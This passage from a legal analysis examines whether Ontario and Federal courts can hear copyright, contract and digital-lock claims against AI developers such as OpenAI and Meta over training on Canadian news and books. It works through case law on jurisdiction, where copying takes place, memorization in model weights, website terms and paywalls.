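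Neither later decision settles that question. Chevron Canada had an office, so the Court had no reason to consider whether the company would have been carrying on business in Ontario without one. Antigua was not selling a digital service to people in British Columbia, and it acted there through independent local firms. The Court repeated Justice LeBel's sentence in both cases, but neither involved an online seller. The sentence still deserves weight, although a judge is freer to depart from a remark like this than from a ruling on the point.

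The three cases also used the idea of carrying on business for different purposes. *Chevron* concerned a traditional rule that allows a company present in a province to be sued there even if the dispute has nothing to do with the province. It makes sense to require a physical presence, such as an office, before exposing a company to such lawsuits. Under *Van Breda*, the defendant can answer that its local business has no real connection with the claim. This distinction supports Justice Kimmel only up to a point, because the sentence about virtual presence first appeared in *Van Breda*.

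A strict requirement of premises would also produce odd results. A developer with one salesperson in a rented room in Toronto would be doing business in Ontario, while a developer with a million paying subscribers in the province but no office there would not. A court can learn little from the location of an office when a company delivers its whole product over the internet. When the Supreme Court of Canada decided *Van Breda* in 2012, it could still leave the question of online trade undecided.

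The main argument against counting online sales as business in Ontario, which troubled Justice LeBel, is that a company selling worldwide may then have to defend itself anywhere in the world. Canadian judges still take this concern seriously. In *Sinclair*, according to York University, Justice Nordheimer wrote for the majority of the Ontario Court of Appeal that taking jurisdiction over the Italian companies would weaken the limits in *Van Breda*.

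But an online seller has more control over its exposure than this argument suggests. It knows or can find out where its paying customers live, and it can refuse to sell in a province whose courts it wants to avoid. A company that accepts Ontario customers month after month differs from one whose website someone in Ontario happens to open. If courts counted sales as business in Ontario but continued to ignore mere access to a website, they would preserve most of the limit that Justice LeBel wanted.

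The publishers' pleading might also satisfy a judge who insisted on something physical. The publishers allege that Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Microsoft Canada, which has its headquarters in Toronto, and that copies of the models run in a Microsoft data centre in the city. If OpenAI controls those copies, it arguably has an indirect presence there of the kind *Chevron* allows. OpenAI would likely respond, based on *H.M.B. Holdings*, that Microsoft is running its own business and not OpenAI's. The outcome would probably depend on the contracts between the two companies.

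*Munchkin v. Angelcare* (2024) is less helpful on this question, though National Law Review's *No Office, No Problem* (2026) presents it alongside the OpenAI ruling. The Federal Court of Appeal held in *Munchkin* that an American parent company could be liable for infringing a Canadian patent even though it had no offices or employees in Canada. The decision was about liability, and a company can infringe a right in Canada without carrying on business in any particular province.

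On balance, Justice Kimmel's conclusion is defensible for a company that sells to Ontario customers on OpenAI's scale, particularly because a good arguable case is a low standard. She left the conclusion more open to challenge than necessary by not addressing *Chevron* and *H.M.B. Holdings*. The conclusion is harder to defend if it extends to companies that only crawl websites, advertise or publish.

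### Four invented developers

The four companies below are invented. All are American and have no offices, staff or servers in Canada. Each has trained an image model on pictures from the Hamilton photographer's website, whose terms of use forbid commercial copying, and she wants to sue in Ontario.

| Invented developer | Users in Ontario | How it got her pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Paying subscribers | Its own crawler |
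| Birch | Anyone can download its model weights for free | A public archive of web pages |
| Cedar | None, because it sells only to American real estate agents | Its own crawler |
| Dogwood | None, because it has blocked Canadians since it launched | A public archive of web pages |

**Alder sells subscriptions to Canadians.** It is in much the same position as OpenAI, because it makes contracts with people in Ontario, charges them every month and runs the service for them whenever they ask for a picture. The photographer's evidence should show that this business is real and lasting, since a dozen subscribers in one month might not be enough. Prices in Canadian dollars, advertisements aimed at Toronto and invoices that include Ontario's sales tax would all help.

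Alder has no physical presence in Ontario, so it would rely on *Chevron* and *H.M.B. Holdings*. It would have more trouble arguing that its Ontario business is unrelated to her claim, because it trained the model it sells there on her pictures. If she lost on this factor, she could turn to the contract factor, since Alder's crawler visited her site. The clause in Alder's user agreement that requires customers to sue in California should not stop her if she never became a customer.

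**Birch only releases free weights.** It uploads its model to an American website, and people anywhere can download it and run it on their own computers. Some of them are in Ontario and may have accepted a licence. But Birch does not charge them, advertise to them, receive their prompts or have any other dealings with them after the download. This is close to Justice LeBel's example of a website that people can open from the province. Many Ontario downloads would not change much unless Birch also made money from them, for example by selling technical support to Ontario companies that use the model.

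The contract factor probably does not help either, because Birch took the pictures from an archive and never visited the photographer's site. Her best alternative is to argue that infringement occurred in Ontario. If the weights contain a substantial part of her photographs in a form that the model can reproduce, anyone who downloads the weights in Ontario arguably makes a new copy there, and Birch may have authorized it. She would need to show that the model can produce her pictures and that Birch, as well as the person downloading, is responsible for the copy.

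Even if she won on jurisdiction, she might lose on copyright. Entangled Text reported that the authors' failed class action against Meta concerned its Llama models, which are also available as downloadable weights. Her claim would have a better chance if she pleaded that the Ontario downloads were themselves infringements.

**Cedar scrapes Canadian sites but has no Canadian customers.** The photographer's most helpful authority is the British Columbia Court of Appeal's statement about Googlebot. It covers data that belongs to people in the province, so it might apply even if she rents space for her website on an American server. It is also sensible to compare Cedar to a furniture maker that regularly sends buyers to Ontario for timber. The furniture maker would be doing business there even if it sold every table in Ohio.

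The comparison is imperfect because the timber buyers, unlike the crawler, visit Ontario in person. Google was also selling advertising in British Columbia while its crawler collected data there, and Justice Kimmel considered OpenAI's crawling together with its sales. No court in either case had to decide whether crawling alone was enough. Because the Supreme Court insists on an actual presence, the photographer would probably lose on this factor if she could point only to crawling.

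She has a better argument under the contract factor. Cedar's crawler visited her website, and she can argue that Cedar accepted her terms and broke them by copying the pictures for commercial use. Under the reasoning Justice Kimmel accepted, she would have a good arguable case that the contract was made in Ontario, even though Cedar has no customers there. Her argument is weakest on whether those terms bind a crawler's operator at all. The infringement factor is less promising, especially if her website is on an American server, because the original file and the new copy would then both have been in the United States.

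**Dogwood blocks Canadian users.** It rejects visitors whose internet addresses appear to be Canadian and does not accept Canadian payment cards. A few people in Ontario may get around the block by disguising their location, but a court is unlikely to find that Dogwood carries on business in the province, because it did not invite them. The block would also help Dogwood at the second step of the *Van Breda* test, as evidence that it had no reason to expect a lawsuit in Ontario.

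Neither substitute works well for the photographer. Dogwood got her pictures from an archive, so it has no obvious contract with her, and it made its copies in the United States. Unless she can find another link to Ontario, she will probably have to sue in the United States. The result could change if Dogwood had used its own crawler. Blocking Canadian customers doesn't stop a crawler from visiting Canadian websites, and the contract argument against Cedar would then apply to Dogwood too. The result could also change if Dogwood had sold subscriptions in Ontario for several years before blocking Canadian customers. Dogwood would argue that it no longer does business there, but she could answer that her claim arises from the years when it did.

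## Whether Canadian copyright law covers training done abroad

Winning on jurisdiction will not help the publishers much if OpenAI's copying did not break Canadian law. According to Carters, OpenAI argues that the Copyright Act cannot apply to acts outside Canada, such as training a model on servers in the United States. Justice Kimmel left that question for later in the case.

The publishers are claiming up to $20,000 for each of 10.65 million works, on the assumption that Canadian law covers the copies in OpenAI's datasets. If the Act covers only what ChatGPT shows to people in Canada, the publishers would have to find ChatGPT answers that reproduced particular articles, and they could probably do that for only a small fraction of those works.

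Parliament can pass laws that apply abroad, but judges presume that it did not mean to unless the statute shows otherwise. The section of the Act that lists a copyright owner's rights does not say where someone has to act to infringe them. These separate rights include the right to reproduce a work in any material form, to communicate it to the public by telecommunication, and to authorize others to do these things. Courts have located infringement differently depending on the right.

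### Two ways to locate an infringement

In *SOCAN v. CAIP* (2004), SOCAN, which collects royalties for composers and music publishers, wanted internet service providers to pay for music that reached their customers, some of it from servers abroad. The Copyright Board, the tribunal that sets such royalties, had decided that a communication takes place in Canada only if it starts from a server in Canada.

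The Supreme Court rejected that rule. Justice Binnie, writing for the majority, held that a transmission between Canada and another country happens in both, and that the Act can apply if the transmission has a real and substantial connection to Canada. A judge considers where the content provider, host server, intermediaries and user are, and how much each location matters depends on the case. Justice LeBel disagreed on this point and would have kept the Board's rule.

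Justice Binnie's reasons also give OpenAI some help. He said his test did not make foreign content providers automatically liable whenever Canadians received their music, and he did not have to decide when they would be liable. He accepted that two countries might both impose duties on a single transmission and thought governments should deal with that by treaty.

Justice Kimmel's reasons, as reproduced in Barry Sookman's annual review, cite 2004 SCC 45, one of several Supreme Court cases involving SOCAN. An endnote to Sookman's comment on her ruling instead gives 2012 SCC 34, a later case, *Entertainment Software Association v. SOCAN*. The 2012 case is also somewhat relevant because the majority held that a company does not "communicate" a musical work to the public when it sends a customer a permanent download of a video game containing it. A crawler also downloads text to keep, so scraping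 most obviously involves the right of reproduction.

Federal judges have used a narrower test for reproduction. Sookman reads *Sirius v. CMRRA/SODRAC* (2010 FCA 348) and *Maier Estate v. Bulger* (2024 FC 1267) as holding that the real and substantial connection test does not apply to reproduction, and that the only relevant factor is where the new copy was fixed in material form. *Sirius* was a Federal Court of Appeal case about satellite radio royalties, and some of the copies were on servers in the United States. *Maier Estate* was a Federal Court case between the estate of the photographer Vivian Maier and a Toronto gallery owner.

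This fixation rule fits the ordinary meaning of reproduction. In *Théberge* (2002), a gallery lifted the ink from posters and transferred it onto canvas. The Supreme Court held that this was not reproduction, because the gallery had made no additional copies. When a crawler downloads an article, the original stays on the publisher's server, and the additional copy is made wherever the crawler's operator saves it.

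Justice Kimmel drew on *Pourshian v. Walt Disney* (2021) to apply *SOCAN* to copying. In that case, a man alleged that *Inside Out* copied a film he had made as a student. Ontario's Divisional Court called it a "false dichotomy" to keep *Van Breda* for torts and *SOCAN* for copyright, since infringement is essentially a tort created by statute. But *Pourshian* was also a dispute about which court could hear a claim, so it is weak support for the idea that a copy made in Iowa infringes Canada's Copyright Act.

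OpenAI cited *Thumbnail Creative Group v. Blu* (2009), a British Columbia decision, to argue that an act outside Canada cannot infringe Canadian copyright. Justice Kimmel answered that the case was about territorial competence, the British Columbia term for a court's power over a defendant, so she did not have to decide whether OpenAI's argument was correct.

The publishers have a good argument for extending *SOCAN*. Under the fixation rule, a developer that trains its model in Toronto has to comply with the Canadian Act, while a competitor can avoid it by renting computers in Iowa, even if both sell the same product to the same Canadians. Justice Binnie refused to make the Act's application depend solely on the location of a server, and the publishers can argue that the same reasoning should apply to copying.

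OpenAI can reply that American law already applies to copies made in the United States. International treaties require each country to protect foreign authors as it protects its own, so the publishers have rights in the United States too. If Canadian law also applied because the articles came from Canada, then by the same logic American publishers could sue a Toronto company under American law for copies it made in Toronto. Courts would then have to decide whether conduct that is legal where it takes place is illegal under another country's law.

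Under current case law, the fixation rule is the better statement of the law on reproduction, because *Sirius* is a unanimous appeal decision on copying and *SOCAN* was about communication. *Sirius* does not bind Ontario judges, but they would want a good reason to read the same words of a federal statute differently. The Supreme Court could still extend *SOCAN* to copying.

### The authors' case against Meta

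*Clare v. Meta Platforms* (2026 FC 1457) shows that the issue can end a lawsuit early. The proposed class action dates from April 2025, and its plaintiffs include Kerry Clare, Stephen Burrows and Arianne Des Rochers, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Kerry Clare et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

According to Sookman's *AI and copyright*, the authors alleged that Meta had downloaded their books, cleaned the files and trained its Llama models on them, infringing copyright each time. Cleaning usually means removing material useless for training, such as page numbers and formatting codes, and it produces a new version of each file. So all three steps involve copying.

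Justice Gagné struck the claim on 24 November 2026. She held that it was "doomed to fail for lack of subject-matter jurisdiction" because everything the authors complained about had taken place outside Canada. She applied the "plain and obvious" standard, under which a judge ends a case only if it has no reasonable chance of success. The claim did not fail for lack of proof that Meta had used the authors' books, and Justice Gagné did not need to decide whether training infringes copyright or whether fair dealing would excuse it.

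The authors' next step depends on the terms of her order. A Federal Court judge normally lets a plaintiff amend a claim if better drafting could save it. With permission to amend, the authors could add allegations about events in Canada, such as Canadians downloading Llama's weights or receiving passages from the books. If the order ended the case outright, they have 30 days, until 24 December 2026, to appeal to the Federal Court of Appeal.

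An amended claim would probably need more than a general statement that Canadians use Llama. A Federal Court ruling described in Barry Sookman's annual review requires a copyright plaintiff to list the works, name their authors, explain who owns them, and state how or where the defendant copied each one.

In another Federal Court case, the trustee of the estate of Bruce Gowers, a British director who made music videos for Queen, sued over videos that had appeared on YouTube. The defendants, who included Queen's production company, argued that any infringement had happened outside Canada. Canadian Lawyer's *Rosenstein v. Queen Productions Limited* reports that this argument failed in January 2026 because it was not plain and obvious that nobody had reproduced or performed the videos in Canada. The judge struck parts of the claim for other reasons but, according to Belmore Law's *MAMMA MIA,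 LET THE CLAIM GO*, gave the trustee permission to amend.

The Federal Court seems willing to hear cases about foreign companies' online activity as long as some of the alleged infringement could have happened in Canada. Gowers was British and the main defendant was a foreign company, but people can watch a YouTube video in Canada. A training run in an American data centre is different because nobody in Canada sees it.

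### How *Clare* fits with the Ontario ruling

The two courts reached opposite results on subject-matter jurisdiction within eleven days. In the OpenAI case, the Court of Appeal for Ontario dismissed an appeal that, Sookman writes, challenged both subject-matter and personal jurisdiction. Justice Gagné then held that her court lacked subject-matter jurisdiction because of where the copying took place.

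Much of this apparent conflict comes from the difference between the courts. The Federal Court has only the powers that statutes give it. If the Copyright Act does not cover the copying, that court has nothing to enforce, so the Act's territorial scope becomes a question about the court's power. The Superior Court's inherent jurisdiction does not depend on the Act. Justice Kimmel drew this contrast more than a year before *Clare*.

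The allegations were also different. The publishers point to servers and customers in Canada, and their contract and unjust enrichment claims do not depend on infringement there. In the authors' case, all the copying took place abroad, so Justice Gagné could strike their claim without suggesting that the publishers' case belongs in another court.

The judges' disagreement about training is harder to explain. Justice Kimmel found a good arguable case of infringement in Ontario, relying on a sequence of events that included using the articles to build GPT models outside the province. Justice Gagné thought a claim about training outside Canada was hopeless. Both applied standards that favour plaintiffs, so the difference in standards does not explain their disagreement. If *SOCAN* governed copying, the authors' claim would have been at least arguable, because they could have pointed to Canadian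 books and Canadian users of Llama.

*Clare* does not bind the judge who will rule on territorial scope in the OpenAI case. OpenAI will no doubt rely on it anyway, because it is recent and its facts about training are close to those in OpenAI's case. Meta made the same argument in October against authors suing it in provincial courts, according to Entangled Text, so a superior court may rule on it before the OpenAI case reaches the question.

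Justice Gagné's wording might give the four authors another chance, because a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction normally leaves the merits undecided. They could consider suing in a superior court. Meta would answer that a judge had already found that all the copying took place abroad, and that the authors should not be able to argue that point again.

### One article, from Toronto to Ottawa

Suppose a Toronto newspaper investigates nursing homes and publishes the article on a server in the city. OpenAI's crawler, running in Iowa, copies the article, and OpenAI stores the text and uses it to train a model there. Later, someone in Ottawa asks the model about nursing homes. This hypothetical follows the publishers' account of how OpenAI works.

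| Stage | Right involved | Where it happens | *SOCAN* test | Fixation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Reproduction | The text leaves Toronto and the new copy appears in Iowa | The Act arguably applies, because the source and the host server are in Canada | The Act does not apply |
| Storage | Reproduction | Iowa | Weaker case, because only the text's origin is Canadian | The Act does not apply |
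| Training | Reproduction | Iowa | Weakest case, resting on the text's origin and later sales in Canada | The Act does not apply |
| Answer | Communication to the public, and perhaps reproduction | From Iowa to Ottawa | The Act can apply, because Canada receives the transmission | Applies to a copy fixed in Ottawa; does not govern communication |

At the scraping stage, the only thing that happens in Toronto is that the newspaper's server sends out a page. OpenAI could argue that the newspaper itself sent the page, as it does for every reader. *SOCAN* is therefore an awkward precedent, because it concerned people who send works to others, while the publishers are complaining about the recipient. The publishers can answer that the server sent the page only because OpenAI's crawler requested it, and that OpenAI made the request in order to take a copy.

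The result could have been different if the crawler had passed the article through a rented computer in Montreal before sending it to Iowa. That would have made a new copy in Canada, even under the fixation rule. OpenAI could not dismiss that copy as a technical step, because the Supreme Court held in *CBC v. SODRAC* (2015) that copies a broadcaster makes only to prepare a program for air still count as reproductions.

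The Copyright Act has an exception for temporary copies that form an essential part of a technological process. It applies only if the copy lasts no longer than the process and is made only to facilitate a use that does not infringe. To rely on it, OpenAI would have to show that the training was lawful. The publishers therefore have good reason to ask for the crawler's network records, which would show every computer an article passed through.

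Storage is harder for the publishers to tie to Canada. OpenAI may keep the text in Iowa for years and copy it between American data centres without involving anyone in Canada. They could argue that scraping and storage are one transaction that began in Toronto. But the Act treats each new copy as a separate infringement, so a Canadian link to the first copy does not automatically extend to the rest.

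During training, the software makes many short-lived copies of the article as it loads the text into the computers' memory and runs the model on it. All of this happens in Iowa. The best remaining link to Canada is OpenAI's later sale of the finished model there. If that were enough, Canadian law would cover almost any foreign training run that used Canadian text for a product with Canadian customers, which is very hard to reconcile with *Clare*.

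The model's answer does reach Canada, but whether it infringes copyright depends on its content. If the answer reports in different wording that inspectors found understaffing at nine homes, it probably uses only facts from the article, which copyright does not protect. If it repeats six paragraphs of the article, the newspaper has a real claim in Canada under either approach.

The newspaper would be in a stronger position if ChatGPT retrieved the article when the person in Ottawa asked the question, instead of relying on its training. The newspaper, its server and the user would then all be in Canada, and only the computer between them would be in Iowa. Of all the copying in the example, this would have the strongest connection to Canada under *SOCAN*. Under the fixation rule, the result would still depend on which data centre handled the request. If a Toronto data centre handled it, OpenAI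 would have made the copy in Canada.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

Even if the training took place abroad, the publishers could also argue that the model itself is an unauthorized reproduction. They already allege that copies of OpenAI's models run in a Microsoft data centre in Toronto. If the weights contain their articles, each copy of the weights there also contains a copy of the articles, and the fixation rule would then favour the publishers.

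Two European courts disagreed about this in November 2025. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* ([2025] EWHC 2863 (Ch)), the photo agency Getty sued the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It then relied on a rule against importing infringing copies, arguing that the model was one because making it in the United Kingdom would have involved copying the photographs.

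Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could fall under the rule. But she held that an "infringing copy" has to contain a copy, or have contained one at some point. Training had adjusted Stable Diffusion's weights without ever storing Getty's photographs in them, so the model was not an infringing copy.

A week later, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite result about song lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI* (42 O 14139/24). GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, showed that ChatGPT would produce the lyrics of nine well-known songs, largely word for word, in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics and that their parameters therefore contained reproductions of them, even though the text existed only as numerical probabilities. It also held that the German exception for text and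 data mining did not cover this kind of copy.

The German and English courts reached different results partly because the evidence differed. GEMA proved that the model could reproduce particular texts, whereas the English judge made no finding that Stable Diffusion stored any of the photographs. An English court might rule differently if a model had memorized a poem, and a German court might reject a claim over a work that nobody can get a model to repeat. The legal questions also differed, since Getty had to show that a rule about imports covered the model.

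Neither decision was final when issued. Getty obtained permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and OpenAI, which said it disagreed with the Munich ruling, could appeal to a higher German court. An appeal court may since have changed either decision, which is worth checking before citing it in Canada. A Canadian judge can consider these foreign trial decisions but does not have to follow them.

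Canadian law also gives the publishers some support. The Act covers reproduction in "any material form whatever", and in *Apple Computer v. Mackintosh Computers* (1990) the Supreme Court held that a program stored in a silicon chip was a copy of the written program, even though nobody could read it by looking at the chip. So looking like a list of numbers does not prevent a model's weights from containing a copy. OpenAI could respond that a chip reproduces a program exactly every time, while a model may produce an article only occasionally and with mistakes.

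The publishers would also have to prove memorization for each work they claim. Models are more likely to memorize text that appears many times in their training data. Famous lyrics appear on thousands of websites, but a local council report may appear on one. The Canadian Press probably has the best chance among the plaintiffs, because many newspapers publish the same agency story. Even so, probably no one could extract more than a small part of the 10.65 million works.

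A plaintiff in Canada could also make Getty's argument about imports. The Copyright Act forbids importing a copy for sale or certain other commercial purposes if the importer knew, or should have known, that making it in Canada would have infringed copyright. This rule helps plaintiffs because it applies even to copies made lawfully abroad. But the plaintiff still has to show that the imported thing is a copy of the work, and Getty lost on that point.

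### Answers shown to users in Canada

Claims about outputs avoid most of the territorial problem, because *SOCAN* applies directly to a transmission that someone in Canada receives. The publishers would still have to show that OpenAI communicated a work to the public, even though ChatGPT answers one person at a time. In *CCH v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a library did not communicate a work to the public by faxing it to a single lawyer.

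A later case helps them more. In *Rogers v. SOCAN* (2012), the same court held that streaming songs to individual customers was communication to the public, because the service offered the same songs to anyone who asked. If ChatGPT would give much the same passage to any Canadian who asked about the nursing homes, its answers are closer to streamed songs than to a library's faxes. OpenAI would have the better argument if the passage appeared once, after an unusual prompt.

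The answer also has to contain a substantial part of the article. Judges mainly consider the quality of what was taken, so a short passage can be enough if it reflects much of the author's skill and judgment. In *Cinar v. Robinson* (2013), the Supreme Court upheld a finding of infringement against the makers of a children's television series who had copied features of an earlier project without copying it word for word. That gives the publishers some basis for challenging close paraphrases, though a weaker one than for fiction, because so much of a news article's value lies in facts.

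OpenAI might argue that the user makes the copy by writing the prompt. The Munich court rejected that argument and held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data and built the models. Canadian judges might treat OpenAI as communicating the text itself, or ask whether it authorized the user to copy. In *CCH*, the library was not liable for its photocopiers, because providing equipment that people could use to infringe does not by itself authorize infringement. But a photocopier does not already contain the articles people copy, as a model that has memorized them does.

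OpenAI's location would be a poor defence to such a claim. National Law Review quotes the Federal Court of Appeal's statement in *Munchkin v. Angelcare* that a person cannot escape liability by making arrangements abroad "that result in infringement of a patent in Canada". That statement still requires an infringement in Canada, so National Law Review goes too far in reading it to mean that companies are liable when the effects are felt in Canada. The statement would help the publishers challenge an answer that reproduces an article in Ottawa, but not a training copy that stays in Iowa.

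Infringing outputs are hard to prove in practice. Getty also gave up its claim about outputs, after Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them. OpenAI can likewise stop a model from repeating articles. This would limit future infringements but not erase past ones, for which OpenAI's records of old conversations may be the only evidence. If the publishers could prove only that answers infringed copyright in 500 articles, they could recover at most $10 million in statutory damages, compared with the $213 billion their claim implies.

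## Claims based on website terms, digital locks and unjust enrichment

If a court applies the fixation rule, the publishers could lose their copyright claim over every article that OpenAI copied onto computers in the United States. Their claims for breach of contract and unjust enrichment do not depend on where the copies were made. If OpenAI promised not to use the articles commercially, it broke that promise wherever its computers were. The circumvention claim is more vulnerable to a ruling on territorial scope, because the ban on breaking digital locks is part of the Copyright Act.

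The publishers also need these claims for the 5.45 million works they neither own nor exclusively license. Sana Halwani, one of the publishers' lawyers, expects many, if not all, future Canadian copyright suits over AI to include alleged breaches of website terms, according to Lenczner Slaght's *Terms of Service and Negligence Claims, Third-Party Liability* (2026).

### Whether a crawler can accept website terms

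A contract requires an offer, an acceptance and something of value from each side. A publisher can argue that it offers access to its site in return for the visitor's promise to limit how they use its articles. Acceptance is harder to prove, because news sites usually put their terms behind a link and state that anyone who uses the site agrees to them. Lawyers call these browsewrap terms, as opposed to clickwrap terms, which a visitor accepts by clicking a button.

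A company may be bound by a website's terms even though its crawler cannot understand them. Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act allows computer programs to form contracts without a person reviewing each step. Canadian courts judge acceptance by what a reasonable observer would conclude from someone's conduct, so the issue is whether a company appears to agree to a website's terms by sending a crawler there.

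Justice Kimmel relied on the British Columbia decision in *Century 21 v. Rogers* (2011 BCSC 1196). Zoocasa, a property search site owned by Rogers, had used a program to copy descriptions and photographs of homes from the website of Century 21, a real estate company. The website's terms forbade this, and Century 21 had told Zoocasa about them. The trial court held that Zoocasa had accepted the terms by using the site. Under the court's test, the website owner has to bring the terms to the user's attention and make them available to read. The judge also considered whether a user is a consumer or a business, and how often it visits. Justice Kimmel noted that Zoocasa had similar terms on its own website.

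OpenAI can cite *Blacklock's Reporter* (2016 FC 1255) in reply. Blacklock's, an Ottawa news service with a paywall, sued the federal government after a subscriber sent two of its articles to the Department of Finance and officials shared them. The Federal Court refused to enforce the website's terms because Blacklock's had not shown that the people involved knew about them. The judge added that a court cannot infer this knowledge from the "supposed sophistication of users", and that a paid service can easily ask its subscribers to confirm they have read the terms.

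That remark is awkward for the publishers, who plead that OpenAI had "actual or constructive notice" of their terms because it is a sophisticated company with similar terms for its own products. Constructive notice means a court treats someone as knowing what they ought to have found out. A judge might accept this inference if they followed *Century 21*, but would want evidence that somebody at OpenAI actually knew about the terms if they followed *Blacklock's*.

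Neither decision binds an Ontario judge, but *Century 21* is closer to the publishers' case because it was a contract claim against a business that scraped a website. In *Blacklock's*, the terms came up in a dispute about fair dealing, and the officials had received the articles by email. However, Zoocasa had received a direct warning, so *Century 21* does not show that a link at the bottom of a page is enough to bind a visitor to the terms.

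### What the publishers' terms forbid

The publishers' terms changed over time, as an appendix to the Toronto Star Newspapers claim shows.

| Publisher | Start of the terms it relies on | Express ban on automated copying | Express ban on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torstar | Before 2015 | 22 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 |
| Postmedia | September 2014 or earlier | From the start | 8 October 2024 |
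| The Globe and Mail | December 2014 or earlier | From the start | 10 August 2023 |
| The Canadian Press | November 2022 | From the start | None quoted |

The publishers say the wording on AI only clarified existing restrictions. OpenAI can answer that they added it because the old terms did not cover training. The publishers have the stronger argument, because a ban on commercial use easily covers copying articles to build a product that OpenAI sells. The Canadian Press's terms, however, date from the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can hardly cover the text that OpenAI had already collected to train the first version.

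CBC/Radio-Canada, which is not in the table, relies on terms from before 2015 that forbid reproduction except in the cases set out in the Copyright Act. The Globe's terms also allow other uses that the law permits. If training were fair dealing, OpenAI could argue that it had not broken either publisher's terms, and those two contract claims would fail along with the copyright claim.

### A website whose robots.txt does not mention AI

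Suppose the publisher of a small news site in Thunder Bay links to the site's terms, which forbid commercial copying, at the bottom of every page. The publisher uses a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away from the login page, but the file does not mention AI. An American developer's crawler copies the whole site every week for two years. The publisher then sends the developer a letter with the terms attached, and the crawler keeps copying the site for another six months.

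The publisher has a strong claim for those last six months under either decision, because the developer knew the terms and kept using the site. For the first two years, the publisher would rely on *Century 21* and argue that a business that visits every week should have looked for the terms. Under *Blacklock's*, it would need evidence of actual knowledge, such as an internal email. The crawler probably copied the page of terms along with everything else, but a stored copy doesn't prove that the developer knew what the terms said.

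A robots.txt file that doesn't block a crawler is weak evidence of permission to train a model. The file traditionally lists which crawlers may visit which pages, not what their operators may do with the text, and a news site has to admit crawlers to appear in search results. The developer would argue that crawlers check robots.txt for instructions and that this file allowed its crawler in. Sookman thinks Justice Kimmel should have considered whether the publishers' sites used such signals.

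The publisher has presumably never objected to search engines, which are also businesses that copy its pages. A judge might therefore conclude that a reasonable crawler operator would not have taken the ban on commercial copying literally. The publisher would probably win for the period after its letter and lose for most of the time before it.

The publishers suing OpenAI are in a better position. They all say they have used robots.txt or similar tools to keep scrapers out, although they began at different times. Since November 2024, OpenAI has had a court document that quotes their terms at length, so it can hardly deny knowing the terms if its crawlers came back after that.

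### What a broken promise is worth

The $20,000 per work that the publishers seek is available only for copyright infringement and circumvention. For breach of contract, they have to prove a loss to receive more than a nominal sum. Century 21, which did not prove one, received only $1,000 for the breach of its terms. The publishers can point to a more concrete loss, because OpenAI has paid other news organizations for licences. OpenAI would answer that if it had kept its promise, it would not have used the articles, and the publishers would still have received nothing.

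The plaintiffs also want a share of OpenAI's profits. In *Atlantic Lottery v. Babstock* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a plaintiff can recover a defendant's profits from a breach of contract only in exceptional cases, when other remedies are inadequate. An injunction may therefore be more valuable to the plaintiffs than damages, because OpenAI would have to negotiate with them if it still wanted to crawl their sites.

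Timing could reduce the award further. In Ontario, plaintiffs generally have two years to sue for breach of contract or unjust enrichment, starting when they discovered the claim or should have discovered it. The publishers filed two days before the second anniversary of ChatGPT's release. They allege scraping since 2015, so OpenAI will probably argue that they should have discovered some of it before ChatGPT's release.

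### Paywalls and robots.txt as digital locks

The Copyright Act defines a technological protection measure as an effective technology, device or component that, in its ordinary operation, either controls access to a work, with the copyright owner's authority, or restricts copying and other acts that the Act reserves to the owner. Circumventing an access control means decrypting the work or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the control without the owner's permission.

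The Act prohibits circumventing access controls. For measures that only restrict copying, it prohibits supplying tools or services for circumvention, but not circumvention itself. The publishers therefore have to show that OpenAI got around a measure that controlled access to their articles.

The five news organizations plead two kinds of digital lock. The Globe, Postmedia and Torstar require an account or subscription on some of their websites, and all five use robots.txt or similar files. The organizations add that many partner sites that republish their work also restrict access to subscribers or account holders.

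Although paywalls look like access controls, most of these let visitors read a limited number of articles for free and count them by IP address, which identifies an internet connection. A crawler that kept changing its address to restart the count would arguably have bypassed the paywall, but one that took only its free articles would not have. Some news sites also send the full text to every visitor and hide it with a script, so a crawler that does not run scripts receives the article without any special effort. OpenAI could argue that such a paywall is not effective. The publishers do not say which of these happened. They infer circumvention from the scraping itself and will need OpenAI's records to prove it.

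The claim based on robots.txt is weaker. The file contains a request, and the server sends the page even to a crawler that ignores it. Canadian judges have read the definition broadly. In *Nintendo v. King* (2017), the Federal Court accepted that the shape of a game cartridge could be an access control. But unlike robots.txt, the shape is a physical barrier, because a cartridge of the wrong shape will not fit into the console. An American judge has held that ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention under the American statute, as Barry Sookman (2025) reports. If a Canadian judge agreed, the CBC and The Canadian Press would have no circumvention claim over their own websites, because they do not plead paywalls there.

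The Act also gives the copyright owner the right to sue for circumvention, so this claim is doubtful for the works that the publishers use under non-exclusive licences, even if a paywall protected those works.

### Where circumvention takes place

The Act has no rule for determining where the circumvention of a digital lock takes place. The fixation rule is of little help, because a person can break a lock without copying anything.

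If a paywall runs on a server in Toronto and a crawler in Iowa tricks it into releasing an article, the publishers could reasonably argue that the circumvention happened in Toronto, where the lock failed. *SOCAN* supports giving weight to the server's location. OpenAI would argue that it acted only in Iowa. OpenAI's argument is stronger if the paywall is a script sent to the visitor's computer, because the script would have run, or failed to run, in Iowa.

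The publishers could therefore win some of their circumvention claims even if the Act did not cover the copying that followed. This may not help them much, because OpenAI says only a small minority of the websites were hosted in Ontario and Quebec in the earlier years. For a paywall on an American server, the publishers would have to rely mainly on the fact that the articles came from Canada.

### The Federal Court of Appeal's ruling in *Blacklock's*

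OpenAI might also argue that fair dealing excuses circumvention. Until March 2026, a decision supported this argument. In that case, Blacklock's had sued Parks Canada, a federal agency, for using a subscriber's password to share its articles within the agency. In July 2020, the government counterclaimed for ten declarations, which are formal statements of the parties' legal position. Blacklock's dropped its lawsuit the next day, but the government pursued the counterclaim.

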